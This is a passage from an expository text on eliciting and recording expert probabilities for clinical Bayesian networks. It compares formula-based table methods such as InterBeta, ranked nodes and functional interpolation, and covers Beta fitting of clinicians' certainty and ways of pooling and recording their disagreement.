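Few clinicians could say whether a variance should be 0.04 or 0.01. Blomaard and colleagues regard the method's reliance on trial and error as one of its main flaws. They also tested an automated version, in which the expert fills in the two extreme rows and every row where just one parent differs from the others. An algorithm then searches for the weights and variance that fit best. For three parents, the expert fills in eight rows.

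In functional interpolation, experts fill in a row for every combination of the parents' best and worst states, and the method interpolates between these anchor rows. With three parents this takes eight rows, the same as automated ranked nodes, but with four it takes 16 instead of ten. The six extra rows describe patients with two high-risk factors and two low-risk ones. A clinician who thinks that frailty matters only in severe infections can show this in the anchor rows, and the method interpolates between those rows instead of fitting a single set of weights to them.

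### Testing the formulas on complete tables

In 2025, Blomaard and colleagues compared these methods on 34 tables that experts had already filled in completely. Some were different experts' versions of the same table. The tables covered honey bees in Britain, household food security in the Australian state of Victoria, and polar bears, and none was clinical.

For each method, a computer searched for the inputs that best reproduced the experts' table. The researchers then measured the error in each row with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If *P* is the experts' row and *Q* the calculated one, the divergence is

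Σ *P* × ln(*P* / *Q*)

with the sum taken over the states of the child. It is zero when the rows are identical. To give an idea of the scale, replacing a row of 60%, 30% and 10% with one of 35%, 45% and 20% gives a divergence of 0.13. The researchers averaged the divergence over all the rows. They also counted how often the two tables agreed on the most likely state.

The largest table, about sea ice in the polar bear network, produced these results:

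| Method | Inputs | Mean divergence | Same most likely state |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterBeta, two extreme rows | 8 | 0.23 | 70.8% |
| InterBeta, with parent weights | 11 | 0.13 | 76.4% |
| InterBeta, with a weight for each parent state | 18 | 0.12 | 73.6% |
| InterBeta, with a weight for each row | 78 | 0.03 | 81.9% |
| Ranked nodes | 16 | 0.35 | 56.9% |
| Automated ranked nodes | 32 | 0.28 | 54.2% |
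| Functional interpolation, lowest-divergence version | 32 | 0.25 | 62.5% |

InterBeta with parent weights needed 96% fewer numbers than the full table and fitted better than either ranked nodes or functional interpolation. The three parent weights gave nearly half the reduction in error that 70 row weights could achieve, so they are well worth asking for. But the calculated table had a different most likely state from the experts' table in almost a quarter of the rows, and in a clinical network those rows might decide a treatment.

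In this test, adding a middle row for a typical case to the two extremes raised the divergence of InterBeta with parent weights from 0.13 to 0.65. The builders of an influenza network in Queensland did elicit a typical case as well as the extremes, and one result is not enough to rule out asking about typical patients. But it is a reason to use the expert's answer to check the formula before building that answer into it.

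These results are best cases, because the software used the full table to choose the inputs. Real clinicians would have to supply the weights from memory. Barons and colleagues had the same advantage in their earlier test, where InterBeta with parent weights reproduced five experts' food security tables with divergences of 0.05 to 0.13. Blomaard and colleagues recommend a trial in which some experts fill in whole tables and others use InterBeta. They also point out that experts get tired when they fill in hundreds of entries, so a table completed by hand may not be better than one filled in by a formula.

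Experts have used interpolation like InterBeta's, for example in *Probabilistic ecological risk assessment for deep‐sea mining*. But there is little evidence for it in clinical networks, so a hospital that adopts it should elicit some of the calculated rows directly and compare them with the calculated values.

Perkusich and colleagues compared Das's weighted sums with ranked nodes by using each method to fill the tables of the same two networks. The networks, from a Brazilian software laboratory, estimated the value of proposed features and screen designs. With both methods, the options that the staff had chosen ranked at or near the top.

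The two methods agreed less on the probabilities than on the rankings. For one screen design, the weighted sums gave a 77% chance of low value, while ranked nodes gave an 89% chance of high value. Perkusich and colleagues measured the differences with the total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The median distance was 0.30 for the features and 0.34 for the designs. The weighted sums matched the experts' expectations in 13 of 15 test scenarios, compared with eight for ranked nodes.

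The two methods used different questions and facilitators, so the formula alone may not explain the gap. It is still worrying for a clinical network that two reasonable procedures can produce such different numbers, because a doctor deciding whether to operate needs the probability of a complication, not just a correct ranking of patients by risk.

### Dominant and interacting parents

Equal weights work badly when one parent matters much more than the rest. In the food security tables, household income had by far the strongest effect. Suppose infection severity dominates the invented table in the same way. With equal weights, a severe infection with low frailty and a short delay has a *W* of only ⅓, so its row is closer to the lowest-risk row than to the highest. When Blomaard and colleagues simulated tables with one very dominant parent, adding parent weights greatly improved the fit.

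They also propose a variant, ExtraBeta, in which experts choose one good row and one bad row that they know well. This would help a clinician who has hardly ever seen the worst-case patient. The variant works best when the two rows are far apart. Experts can ensure this by putting the dominant parent in its best state for one row and its worst for the other.

Parent weights can't represent an interaction between parents. With clinician D's weights, going from a short to a long delay adds 0.25 to *W* however severe the infection is. For a mild infection in a patient with low frailty, this lowers the probability of no deterioration from 87% to 54%. If delay matters only in severe infections, 54% is far too low. InterBeta with row weights can correct this, since the clinician can move that row back towards the lowest-risk row. But every row still has to lie on the line between the two extreme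 curves, so a combination of parent states with a completely different pattern needs its own elicited row.

Barons and colleagues suggest generating the table first and having experts adjust it, because this takes less time than starting from scratch. They cite a project by Hassall and others in which people made few changes to the generated tables because they were short of time or unsure of their own views. An expert's approval of a calculated table is therefore weaker evidence than an answer the expert gives before seeing the calculated number.

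Drury, Barons and Smith (2025), in *Surjective Independence of Causal Influences for Local Bayesian Network Structures*, argue that the assumption that each parent acts independently of the others is usually too strong for complex systems. They propose sorting the parents into groups that must act independently of each other, while allowing parents within a group to interact.

### Changing the graph instead

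Changing the graph around a table can also shrink it. In the invented example, a new three-state node called "vulnerability" could combine frailty and delay, so that deterioration would depend only on infection and vulnerability. The two smaller tables would together need 36 free entries instead of 54, and every question would mention two characteristics instead of three. If the clinicians could agree on a fixed rule for vulnerability, the team would need only 18 entries.

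Drury and colleagues tested several such changes on the anxiety node of the Spanish cardiovascular network. Its parents are sex, depression, hypertension and sleep duration, and its table has 24 rows with one free entry each. They looked for the version of each simplified structure that came closest to the table learned from patient data. Dividing their total errors by 24 gives the average error per row, in percentage points:

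| Change | Probabilities needed | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one parent | 12 | 2.7 |
| Merge two parents with a fixed rule | 8 | 2.1 |
| Merge all four parents with a fixed rule | 2 | 5.3 |
| Let each parent act separately | 9 | 2.3 |
| Group the parents that interact | 14 | 1.5 |

Anxiety was rare in many of the rows, so an error of two points can be large relative to the true figure. These results are also best cases because experts would struggle to make the same choices. The best parent to remove was depression, which few clinicians would have picked as irrelevant to anxiety. The rules for combining parents came from a computer search through thousands or even millions of possibilities, which no panel could carry out.

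Merging two parents looks like the most practical choice. It needed the fewest probabilities apart from the crude two-number version, and clinicians can discuss in ordinary language whether two risk factors belong together. Drury and colleagues recommend first removing any parents with little influence, then considering a merger. They also recommend recording the altered structure, even if the published network shows the original one.

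### What to record about a calculated table

A reader who sees 81 probabilities to three decimal places will assume that somebody judged them. A column for the source of each row prevents this. For clinician D's table, part of the record might look like this:

| Infection, frailty, delay | *W* | None | Moderate | Severe | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mild, low, short | 0 | 86.8% | 12.8% | 0.4% | elicited |
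| mild, low, long | 0.25 | 53.9% | 41.6% | 4.5% | calculated; clinician D objected |
| severe, low, short | 0.5 | 21.0% | 58.0% | 21.0% | calculated; no expert saw it |
| severe, medium, short | 0.625 | 10.6% | 53.5% | 35.9% | calculated; clinician D accepted it |
| severe, high, long | 1 | 0.4% | 12.8% | 86.8% | elicited |

In the full table, 25 of the 27 rows would be calculated. If clinician D looked at only two of the calculated rows, no expert would have seen the other 23, which contain 69 of the table's 81 entries.

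The modellers should also record the method, the software version and everything else needed to recalculate the table. For InterBeta, this means the clinician's original answers for the anchor rows, the fitted curves, the weights before and after normalising, the value given to each parent state and the type of average. For noisy-OR, they should record the leak and the exact question behind each *p*. For a trend, they should record the starting row, the expert's words and how the team interpreted them. If several clinicians took part, the modellers should record whether they combined the clinicians' anchor rows first or calculated a full table for each clinician and then combined the tables.

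Perkusich and colleagues give a good example of how to document ranked nodes. For each child node, they list the type of average or maximum used, the variance, the parent weights and how far the formula's output was from the rows the experts supplied. The last figure is worth reporting because a large value means the formula could not reproduce even the answers the experts gave.

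## Recording how certain each expert is

Two clinicians may both estimate a 50% probability of severe deterioration for the same row of a probability table, although one has treated hundreds of such patients and the other about ten. If the table records only the 50%, nobody can tell how much new patient data should change each estimate.

A Beta distribution can hold the difference. Its two numbers, α and β, work like counts of patients with and without the outcome, and their sum is the equivalent sample size, *n*. With a mean of *m* = α/*n*, the standard deviation is

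√(*m*(1 − *m*) / (*n* + 1))

To update the distribution, the modeller adds the real patients with the outcome to α and those without it to β. Suppose 8 of the next 10 patients deteriorate severely:

| | Less certain clinician | More certain clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Belief about the probability | Beta(5,5) | Beta(50,50) |
| Equivalent sample size | 10 | 100 |
| Mean | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Standard deviation | 0.15 | 0.05 |
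| Belief after 10 patients | Beta(13,7) | Beta(58,52) |
| New mean | 0.65 | 0.53 |

The less certain clinician's answer has the same weight as the 10 real patients, so the new mean is halfway between 0.50 and 0.80. The more certain clinician's answer has ten times that weight, so it hardly changes.

Here, a Beta curve shows how one clinician's belief is spread over the possible values of a single probability. InterBeta also uses Beta curves, but to spread patients over the states of a node.

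Bojke and colleagues warn that experts may report how much patients vary when asked how sure they are. For example, a clinician who knows quite well what share of frail patients deteriorate might still give a range of 10% to 90% because some are at far greater risk than others. Asking about the whole group helps prevent this confusion. *A comparison of two methods for expert elicitation in health technology assessments* told clinicians to consider the entire population of patients with a stated condition, then asked what proportion would have the outcome.

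### Ratings, bounds, quartiles and chips

The quickest method is to have the clinician rate each answer, for example as "very sure", "fairly sure" or "guessing". This takes a few seconds per row and shows which rows to revisit. But unless everyone agrees beforehand what each rating means numerically, the ratings can't determine how much weight an answer gets against patient data. In the student test of the Dutch scale, people's certainty was unrelated to whether they were right.

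Bounds give more information about an expert's certainty. *Are Experts Well-Calibrated* describes a three-step question in which the expert gives a best estimate, a lower bound and an upper bound. The bounds are often tied to stated percentiles. If they are the 10th and 90th percentiles, the interval has 80% coverage, meaning the expert sees an 80% chance that the true value lies inside it.

A four-step question lets experts choose the confidence level of their interval. In *Assessing the probability of introduction and spread of avian influenza (AI) virus*, experts gave a minimum, a maximum and a most likely value for each probability, then stated how confident they were, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lay between the minimum and maximum. The researchers converted all the answers to 80% intervals, which requires an assumption about the shape of the expert's distribution. If a clinician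 is 60% confident that a probability lies between 40% and 60%, stretching the range in proportion gives an 80% interval of 37% to 63%, while assuming a normal distribution gives 35% to 65%.

Bisection finds the quartiles by repeatedly splitting a range into two equally likely parts. For clinician B and the worst-case row of the invented example, it could go like this:

1. The facilitator asks for the lowest and highest plausible values, and clinician B says 10% and 80%.
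2. Clinician B picks a value that the true probability is equally likely to be above or below. This is the median, 45%.
3. The facilitator says, "Suppose it is below 45%," and asks for the value that splits that part in half. Clinician B says 35%.
4. The same question about the upper part gives 55%.

Clinician B should now be equally willing to bet that the true value lies between 35% and 55% or that it lies outside that range. If B prefers one bet, the quartiles need adjusting.

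In the chips-and-bins method, the facilitator divides the scale into bins and the expert distributes a fixed number of chips among them, usually 20 chips worth 5% each. The chips form a histogram of the expert's belief. In *How Does Reviewing the Evidence Change Veterinary Surgeons' Beliefs*, the chips were five-pence coins with adhesive putty on them, which the vets could easily move on a laminated sheet.

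### Which method experts handle best

These methods are hard to test because nobody can look up what a clinician really believes. Bojke (2021), the full report on the project that produced the reference case, describes an experiment designed to avoid this problem. Seventy-two students with a health background at the University of York played a game in which they treated simulated patients with one of two pills and saw how many got better. Because the students' only information about the pills came from the game, the researchers could calculate how uncertain each student should be about a pill's success rate.

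Each student played four times, twice with plentiful evidence (25 clinic days of 6 to 13 patients) and twice with little evidence (10 days on which the success rate itself varied). In each condition they used bisection once and chips once, which gave 288 distributions in all.

The students' average estimates showed no bias with either chips or bisection, but the median student's distribution had a standard deviation about four times too large when evidence was plentiful and just over half the correct size when it was thin. Students seem to have given distributions of similar width however much evidence they had seen. Bisection produced even wider distributions than chips when evidence was plentiful, and the two methods did about equally well when it was thin. Chips were the choice of 65% of the students for future use, and 32% chose bisection.

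Gorelova, Rysankova and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of Elicitation Approaches in Early Stage HTA Applied on Artificial Thymus*, compared 20 chips, in the form of crosses on paper, with a much coarser method. Four clinicians and four laboratory specialists in immunology answered questions about an artificial thymus, which nobody had yet tried in humans, for children born without a working one. They first drew a histogram, then gave a percentage for each of four fixed intervals: 0–25%, 25–50%, 50–75% and 75–100%. A statistical test compared the two sets of answers:

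| Question | *p*-value for a difference |
|---|---|
| Share of patients eligible for the treatment | 0.40 |
| Share who would improve | 0.007 |
| Share who would die because of it | 0.0003 |
| Survival after existing transplants (published figure: 73%) | 0.07 |

The answers differed significantly on two of the four questions. However, the experts always drew the histogram first, so they may have changed their minds by the time they filled in the intervals. The *p*-values are also only a rough guide, because the test assumes independent observations and each expert's percentages are not independent.

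All eight found the four intervals easier to understand, and seven thought them more reliable. Six of the eight rated their own statistical skills as basic. Even so, four intervals are too coarse for most clinical tables. An expert who puts all the probability in the lowest interval could mean a death rate of 2% or 20%. Chips with bins of 5 or 10 points are a better starting point, and a pilot will show whether the panel can use them.

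### Fitting a Beta distribution

Chips are the easiest answers to convert by hand. Suppose that clinician B, asked to use chips for the same row, places them like this:

| Bin | 10–20% | 20–30% | 30–40% | 40–50% | 50–60% | 60–70% | 70–80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

Treating each chip as if it lay in the middle of its bin gives a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation, *s*, of 0.145. Rearranging the earlier formula gives the equivalent sample size:

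*n* = *m*(1 − *m*) / *s*² − 1 = 0.2475 / 0.021 − 1 ≈ 10.8

Then α = 0.45 × 10.8 = 4.9 and β = 0.55 × 10.8 = 5.9. Clinician B's belief is Beta(4.9, 5.9), which is equivalent to having observed about 11 patients.

For quartiles, software usually searches for the α and β whose curve comes closest to having 25%, 50% and 75% of its area below the three values. With only two parameters, a Beta distribution can't match every set of three quartiles exactly. The facilitator should show the clinician the fitted curve and ask whether it looks right, especially at the ends, where the clinician gave no answer.

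Bounds are useless for fitting unless the coverage is known. Clinician A's best estimate for the row was 45%, with a range of 40% to 50%. If the curve is roughly normal, the equivalent sample size depends on the coverage as follows:

| Coverage of clinician A's range | Equivalent sample size |
|---|---|
| 50% | 44 |
| 68% | 98 |
| 80% | 162 |
| 95% | 379 |

The same two bounds could be equivalent to data from 44 patients or 379, depending on which percentiles they represent. Published elicitations often don't specify this. Of the six survival studies that Forsyth and colleagues reviewed, five asked for upper and lower limits, and only one stated which percentiles these should be. In one NICE appraisal, it was unclear how the experts had expressed their uncertainty.

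The facilitator can also use the equivalent sample size to check an expert's range during the interview. If clinician A's range corresponds to a sample of 379 patients and clinician A has treated 30, the facilitator can point this out and ask whether the range should be wider. Published studies may justify a narrow range, but clinician A should then be able to name them.

### Several states at once

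For a node with three or more states, the Dirichlet distribution replaces the Beta. Its counts add up to one total, *n*, which sets a single level of certainty for the whole row, even if the clinician is surer of some states than others.

The questions can still cover each state separately. Bojke describes a melanoma study by Wilson and others in which experts divided 100 patients among the stages of the disease they might be in six months later. Software kept the total at 100. The experts then gave a lower and an upper limit for each stage, with no restriction on the totals.

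Suppose clinician A gives a row as 60% none, 30% moderate and 10% severe, with 68% ranges of 50–70%, 25–35% and 5–15%. Leaving out the small correction of 1, the three ranges imply sample sizes of 24, 84 and 36. One cautious rule is to use the lowest, which gives Dirichlet counts of 14.4, 7.2 and 2.4. This makes the row easier for data to change, but it discards some of clinician A's knowledge by widening the range for the moderate figure from 5 points either way to about 9.

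### Three cardiologists and 200 babies

The cautious rule comes from *Assessment, criticism and improvement of imprecise subjective probabilities* (Spiegelhalter, Franklin and Bull, 2013), first presented in 1989. The paper is still one of the few studies to elicit ranges for a whole set of clinical tables and then compare them with patient data.

Great Ormond Street Hospital in London received about 200 newborns a year with suspected congenital heart disease. Its doctors wanted a system to help them diagnose babies by telephone before transfer. Three paediatric cardiologists estimated how often each of 27 diseases would produce each possible answer to 24 questions, a total of 999 independent assessments. The researchers asked them to avoid false precision by agreeing on a range for each assessment. Nobody told them how to arrive at the ranges or what coverage they should have.

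The researchers therefore had to choose an interpretation afterwards. They assumed a chance of about two to one that the true frequency lay in the range, and treated half the range as one standard deviation. The cardiologists had said that 30–40% of babies with hypoplastic left heart, an underdeveloped left side of the heart, would be grunting. This gives

*n* = 0.35 × 0.65 / 0.05² = 91

so the range counts as 32 grunting babies out of 91. Spiegelhalter and colleagues call this an implicit sample. Over the following year, 7 of 19 such babies grunted, and the estimate moved only from 35.2% to 35.5%. The first estimate had been very good.

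To criticise the assessments, the researchers used the middle of each range and calculated the Brier score, a penalty for putting low probabilities on what actually happens. If *p*ᵢ is the probability given to answer *i*, and *e*ᵢ is 1 for the answer that occurred and 0 for the others, the score is

½ Σ(*e*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ)²

The score runs from 0 for a perfect prediction to 1 for complete confidence in a wrong answer. For babies with aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, the cardiologists gave a 95.4% probability that the main problem would be heart failure and 4.6% that it would be a murmur without symptoms. One such baby had only the murmur, so the prediction scored 0.91. The average score over 3,944 answers was 0.12.

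Some diseases vary a lot between babies, so even good judgement can produce a high score. The researchers therefore subtracted the score expected if the cardiologists' probabilities were right. The difference is positive, on average, when the probabilities are too extreme. The cardiologists' probabilities tended to be somewhat too extreme but were close overall. For example, of 297 events given a probability of 41–50%, 44% occurred.

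Answers of 0% caused the worst problems. The cardiologists gave this answer for 3,210 events that could be checked against the data, and 74 of them happened. A range of 0–0% has no width, so the formula gives it an infinite sample size. If every other answer to a question is also 0% or 100%, no amount of data can change the row. This happened with the main problem in non-urgent heart disease. The cardiologists were certain it would be a murmur without symptoms, but only 11 of 21 babies had a murmur without symptoms. Spiegelhalter and colleagues suggest reading every zero as 0–4%, which is equivalent to seeing the event in about 1 of 49 babies.

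Some of these misses may not have been the cardiologists' fault, because they had in mind what a specialist would find at the hospital, whereas the data came from referring doctors on the telephone. The test also included few babies with the rarer conditions, and only four with aortic stenosis.

### Nine surgeons and the pancreatic cancer network

*Expert Judgment Supporting a Bayesian Network*, published in 2025, reports distributions fitted to surgeons' answers. The modellers invited 12 academic surgeons to supply distributions for 12 variables known at diagnosis, and nine agreed. The nine gave quartiles individually through an online survey, then discussed the anonymous answers as a group. The modellers fitted a curve to each surgeon's answers, averaged the curves and, for variables with two states, converted the result into a Beta distribution.

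The published Beta distributions have equivalent sample sizes between 5.6 patients (absence of symptoms) and 22.5 (absence of diabetes), so data from a few dozen real patients would outweigh any of them. The small sizes may reflect disagreement among the surgeons rather than each surgeon's own uncertainty, because averaging the curves of surgeons who disagree also produces a wide curve.

The wording of the questions may also have widened the curves. The paper describes the quartiles as the "worst" and "best" clinical scenarios. A surgeon who took this literally would give values near the limits of what is possible, but the truth should have a 50% chance of falling outside the range between the lower and upper quartiles.

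Publishing the parameters lets readers find mistakes. The table gives a standard deviation of 0.65 for the share of patients diagnosed before 2015. No distribution between 0 and 1 can have a standard deviation above 0.5, and the Beta(3.85, 2.08) distribution printed beside it has a standard deviation of 0.18. The curve for CA 19-9, a tumour marker in the blood, puts roughly a quarter of its probability on negative levels, which are impossible.

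The paper also reports missing answers, which few elicitation studies do. Two surgeons gave incomplete answers about age and one gave none about tumour size. According to the paper, reducing the answers to a mean and a standard deviation may have lost information. The modellers have not yet tested the network on patients, so nobody knows whether the surgeons' distributions were accurate.

### Intervals that are too narrow

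Outside the laboratory, experts' intervals usually miss the true value more often than they should. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast* examined 75% intervals for four outcomes of the COVID-19 pandemic. Well-calibrated intervals would have contained three of the four outcomes on average. The 93 experts' intervals contained an average of 1.82, or about 45%, which was far more than the 0.68 for laypeople who were good with numbers.

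Clinicians can be just as overconfident about their own patients. For *Expert Elicitation for Latent Growth Curve Models*, Veen, Egberts and colleagues (2020) asked 14 nurses and psychologists at Dutch burn centres about post-traumatic stress in children with burns. They estimated the children's average score in the first month, on a scale from 0 to 100, and how it would change over a year. In questionnaires from 100 children, the average started at about 23 and fell by about 15 points.

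One expert reported "a lot of uncertainty", then gave a 99% interval of 27 to 42 for the starting score and a rise of 1 to 6 points over the year. A flat distribution, which treats every possible value as equally likely, was closer to the children's data than 11 of the 14 experts' distributions for the starting score and 12 of the 14 for the change. The questionnaires may have understated the children's symptoms, which would explain some of the experts' errors. But several experts were confident that scores would rise while others were confident that they would fall, so some of them must have been wrong.

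*The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* notes that anchoring bias may be part of the reason experts give ranges that are too narrow. If experts start from their best estimate, they set both bounds too close to it. Bojke and colleagues therefore suggest asking for the plausible bounds first, and asking for each bound separately from the median.

*Health Opportunity Costs* asked clinicians and policy experts for 80% intervals because these typically show less overconfidence than intervals with higher coverage. A clinician can picture the upper limit of an 80% interval, which would be exceeded one time in ten, more easily than that of a 99% interval, which would be exceeded one time in 200.

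Asking experts how confident they are in a range may make them reconsider it. *Group elicitations yield more consistent, yet more uncertain experts*, a study of risks to bays in New Zealand, combined this with group workshops and found that discussion also widened the intervals. Widening intervals is an improvement only if they were too narrow before, as the York students with plentiful evidence show.

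Training and graphs are less dependable. In *Attribution of country level foodborne disease to food group and food types*, a study of three African countries, no individual expert passed a test of statistical accuracy despite dedicated training sessions. In the burns study, the software drew each expert's distribution, but only three of the 14 experts used the picture to revise their answers. A facilitator should probably rely first on the order of the questions and the 80% coverage, and use training to explain them. The panel can then answer practice questions with known answers to see how often its intervals miss the true value.

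### What the network should store

Most Bayesian network software stores one number per table entry, which is enough for a single patient. Spiegelhalter and colleagues point out that the correct probability for the next case is the mean of the distribution, however wide it is. Beta(5,5) and Beta(50,50) both give the next patient a 50% risk.

Without a record of the equivalent sample size, a hospital that later collects new data has to guess how much weight to give the experts' numbers. Users also can't tell a risk that everyone knows to be 50% from one put at 50% when nobody knows much about it. Sahlin, Helle and Perepolkin (2020) make this point about environmental risks in *This Is What We Don't Know*, where a single probability can hide whether the outcome is unpredictable or the evidence is poor. A complication rate that a surgeon quotes to a patient can hide the same difference.

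One remedy is to keep the distributions by storing the Beta or Dirichlet counts beside each row. The modeller then draws a random set of tables from these distributions, runs the network, and repeats this perhaps a thousand times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the output is. The network needs no change, since each run uses ordinary tables.

The other is a credal network, which replaces single probabilities with intervals and calculates the lowest and highest output they allow. In the X-ray example, suppose the experts will say only that between 5% and 15% of patients without cancer have a positive result. After a positive X-ray, the probability of cancer is then between 30% and 57%. Sahlin and colleagues list software for such networks, including JavaBayes and OpenCOSSAN, as well as applications to maritime accidents and fire risk.

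Intervals suit experts who can give limits but cannot say which values inside them are more likely. However, the bounds on the output come from setting every input to its least favourable value at once, so they may become too wide to be useful in a large network. Intervals also have no equivalent sample size, so it is less clear how to update them with patient data. Distributions are usually the better choice for a clinical network that will keep collecting data.

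Recording certainty takes extra time with either method. Asking for three quartiles for each of the 54 free entries in the invented table would require 162 answers per clinician. A team could instead ask for one range per row, for the probability of the most important state, and use it to set the equivalent sample size for the whole row. That takes 27 ranges, or two if the team calculates the table from the best-case and worst-case rows. The team could then use a sensitivity analysis to find the entries that most affect the diagnosis, and elicit full distributions only for those.

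For the probability of severe deterioration in the worst-case row, the stored record might look like this:

| Clinician | Method | Original answer | Coverage | Fitted distribution | Equivalent sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | bounds | 45%, from 40% to 50% | 80% | Beta(73, 89) | 162 |
| B | 20 chips | 1, 2, 4, 6, 4, 2, 1 in bins from 10% to 80% | not needed | Beta(4.9, 5.9) | 11 |
| C | bounds | 20%, from 15% to 25% | 80% | Beta(21, 83) | 104 |

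A critic may think that clinician A's 80% interval should be treated as a 50% interval. If the record includes the original answers, the critic can refit the interval, which reduces its weight from 162 patients to 44, and check whether any diagnosis changes.

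## Combining different answers and recording the disagreement

Even when several clinicians answer the same question, the network needs one probability for each table entry. Averaging their answers is quick, but whether the average makes sense depends on why they disagree.

### Four reasons for different answers

Clinicians' answers may differ because they read the question differently. In *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020) describe an elicitation with three specialists for a trial of a new test for motor neurone disease. On four questions, one specialist's answers were far from the other two's. Those were the only questions that asked for a number of people out of 100,000 instead of a percentage, and the three specialists' answers moved closer after they discussed them. Discussion works well in such cases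 because people usually have little left to disagree about once they find out that they answered different questions.

Experts may also know different evidence, and discussion helps with this too. In the same elicitation, the specialists with lower estimates for the new test raised them after hearing a colleague's reasoning about the different types of the disease.

Clinicians at different hospitals may give different answers and both be right, because they may see different patients. For example, fewer patients may deteriorate at hospital 2 if a specialist nurse there reviews every frail patient on arrival. Discussion can reveal such a difference but shouldn't remove it from the answers. The modellers could give each hospital its own table, or add the hospital as a parent of deterioration, which doubles the number of rows in the deterioration table.

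Finally, some answers are wrong. A clinician may put a figure in the wrong column or give too much weight to one dramatic case. Colleagues can often catch a slip, but they are unlikely to correct an error they share, and clinicians who have the same training and see the same patients often share errors.

### Pooling one row

Pooling means combining several experts' probabilities by a formula. Suppose the five clinicians in the invented example answer the worst-case row as shown below. Clinician D's answers come from the InterBeta example, rounded to whole percentages. The other clinicians' answers replace the figures used earlier to illustrate certainty.

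| | None | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician A | 15% | 35% | 50% |
| Clinician B | 5% | 40% | 55% |
| Clinician C | 5% | 35% | 60% |
| Clinician D | 0% | 13% | 87% |
| Clinician E | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| **Mean** | 9.0% | 32.6% | 58.4% |
| **Median** | 5% | 35% | 55% |
| **Geometric mean, rescaled** | 0% | 34.9% | 65.1% |

For severe deterioration, the mean is 0.58 and the median 0.55. A third option is to average on the log-odds scale. The modeller converts each probability *p* to ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which gives 0, 0.20, 0.41, 1.90 and −0.41 for clinicians A to E. The average is 0.42, and converting it back gives

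1 / (1 + e^(−0.42)) = 0.60

Clinician D's estimate raises the log-odds average more than it raises the ordinary mean, because the log-odds scale stretches distances near 0 and 1. The stretching matters more for rare events. For example, the ordinary mean of 1% and 10% is 5.5%, while the log-odds average is 3.2%.

With three or more states, the equivalent rule is to take the geometric mean of each column and rescale the results to add up to 100%. A single zero in a column then makes the pooled figure zero. Clinician D's 0% for "none" has this effect even though clinician E said 20%. D's zero was only a rounded 0.4%, and with the unrounded row the pooled figure would be 5%. Medians also need rescaling, because the three in the table add up to only 95%, and this moves "severe" from 55% to 58%. The arithmetic means always add up to 100%, and one clinician's zero can't reduce a pooled figure to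 zero, so the arithmetic mean is the simplest default for a whole row.

The usual measure of disagreement is the standard deviation of the answers:

*s* = √(Σ(*p*ᵢ − *p̄*)² / (*n* − 1))

where *p̄* is the mean. For severe deterioration it is 0.18, or 18 percentage points, which is a good reason to ask questions before choosing a formula. The facilitator asks what each clinician counted as severe. Clinician D had included any move to a ward with closer monitoring, and the other four had counted only intensive care or death. Using the narrower definition, clinician D changes the answer to 55%. The mean and the log-odds average both fall to 52%, the standard deviation falls to 8 points, and the median stays at 55%.

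If the team had published only the original mean of 58%, readers couldn't have known that one clinician in five had answered a different question, or distinguished this panel from one whose members all said between 56% and 60%. The damage would have been greater if the team had used clinician D's row as an anchor row, since all 25 calculated rows in the InterBeta example depend on it. Publishing only the median would have protected this one entry, but it would also have hidden the misunderstanding.

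An unusual answer can be right. If clinician D had been the only one with much experience of such patients, dropping the 87% would have discarded the panel's best answer.

### Pooling whole distributions

If the experts have given distributions, the modeller can pool those. Williams and colleagues give the two standard formulas. The linear pool is a weighted average of the curves, and the logarithmic pool is a weighted geometric mean:

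Linear: *f*(θ) = Σ *w*ᵢ *f*ᵢ(θ)

Logarithmic: *f*(θ) = *k* × ∏ *f*ᵢ(θ)^*w*ᵢ

Here θ is the unknown probability, *f*ᵢ is expert *i*'s distribution and *w*ᵢ is that expert's weight. The weights add up to one, and *k* makes the area under the combined curve equal to one. If the *n* experts have equal weights, each *w*ᵢ is 1/*n*.

The choice can matter a lot. For example, the distributions stored for clinicians A, B and C in the section on certainty were Beta(73, 89), Beta(4.9, 5.9) and Beta(21, 83). A and C were both confident, but A's estimate was around 45% and C's was around 20%.

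| | Mean | Standard deviation | Equivalent sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 37% | 15 points | about 10 |
| Logarithmic pool | 36% | 5 points | about 92 |

The variance of an equally weighted linear pool is the average of the experts' own variances plus the variance of their means. Disagreement between experts therefore adds to the uncertainty in the linear pool, and in this example it accounts for nearly two-thirds of the total variance. The logarithmic pool is much narrower and puts most of its probability between 30% and 40%, a range that both A and C considered unlikely. Williams and colleagues warn of this effect and used linear pooling.

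A linear pool can have more than one peak, as the equally weighted pool did for three quantities in the motor neurone disease study. One pooled curve made values near 0.8 and near 1 likely but values around 0.9 unlikely, which no single expert would plausibly believe. The curve does accurately describe a divided panel, and it shows the modeller that the specialists still have something to discuss.

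### Delphi and the personality disorder network

In the Delphi method, experts respond to one another's answers without meeting:

1. Each expert fills in a questionnaire alone.
2. The facilitator sends everyone a summary of the group's answers, along with the expert's own.
3. Each expert keeps or changes the answer.
4. The facilitator repeats the cycle for a fixed number of rounds or until the answers are close enough.

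With Delphi, nobody has to travel, and a senior colleague can't dominate because the answers are anonymous. But Soares and colleagues, in their comparison of elicitation protocols, point out that the limited contact makes Delphi less suitable for complex questions. If the summary contains only numbers, clinician D might see that 87% is high and move towards the group without discovering that the others used a different definition, which would reduce the spread without correcting the misunderstanding.

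García-Franco, Díez and Carrasco (2022), in *Probabilistic graphical model for the evaluation of the emotional and dramatic personality*, used the Delphi method to obtain probabilities for a Bayesian network covering five personality disorders. Seven psychologists estimated how often each symptom occurs in people with a given disorder and in people with none. They answered by email without knowing who the others were. In the second round, each psychologist could change only the answers that lay more than one standard deviation from the group's mean. They changed about 80% of those, but average agreement rose only from 66% to 72%. The researchers stopped there because they were concerned that another round would reduce the diversity of answers by pulling everyone towards the mean.

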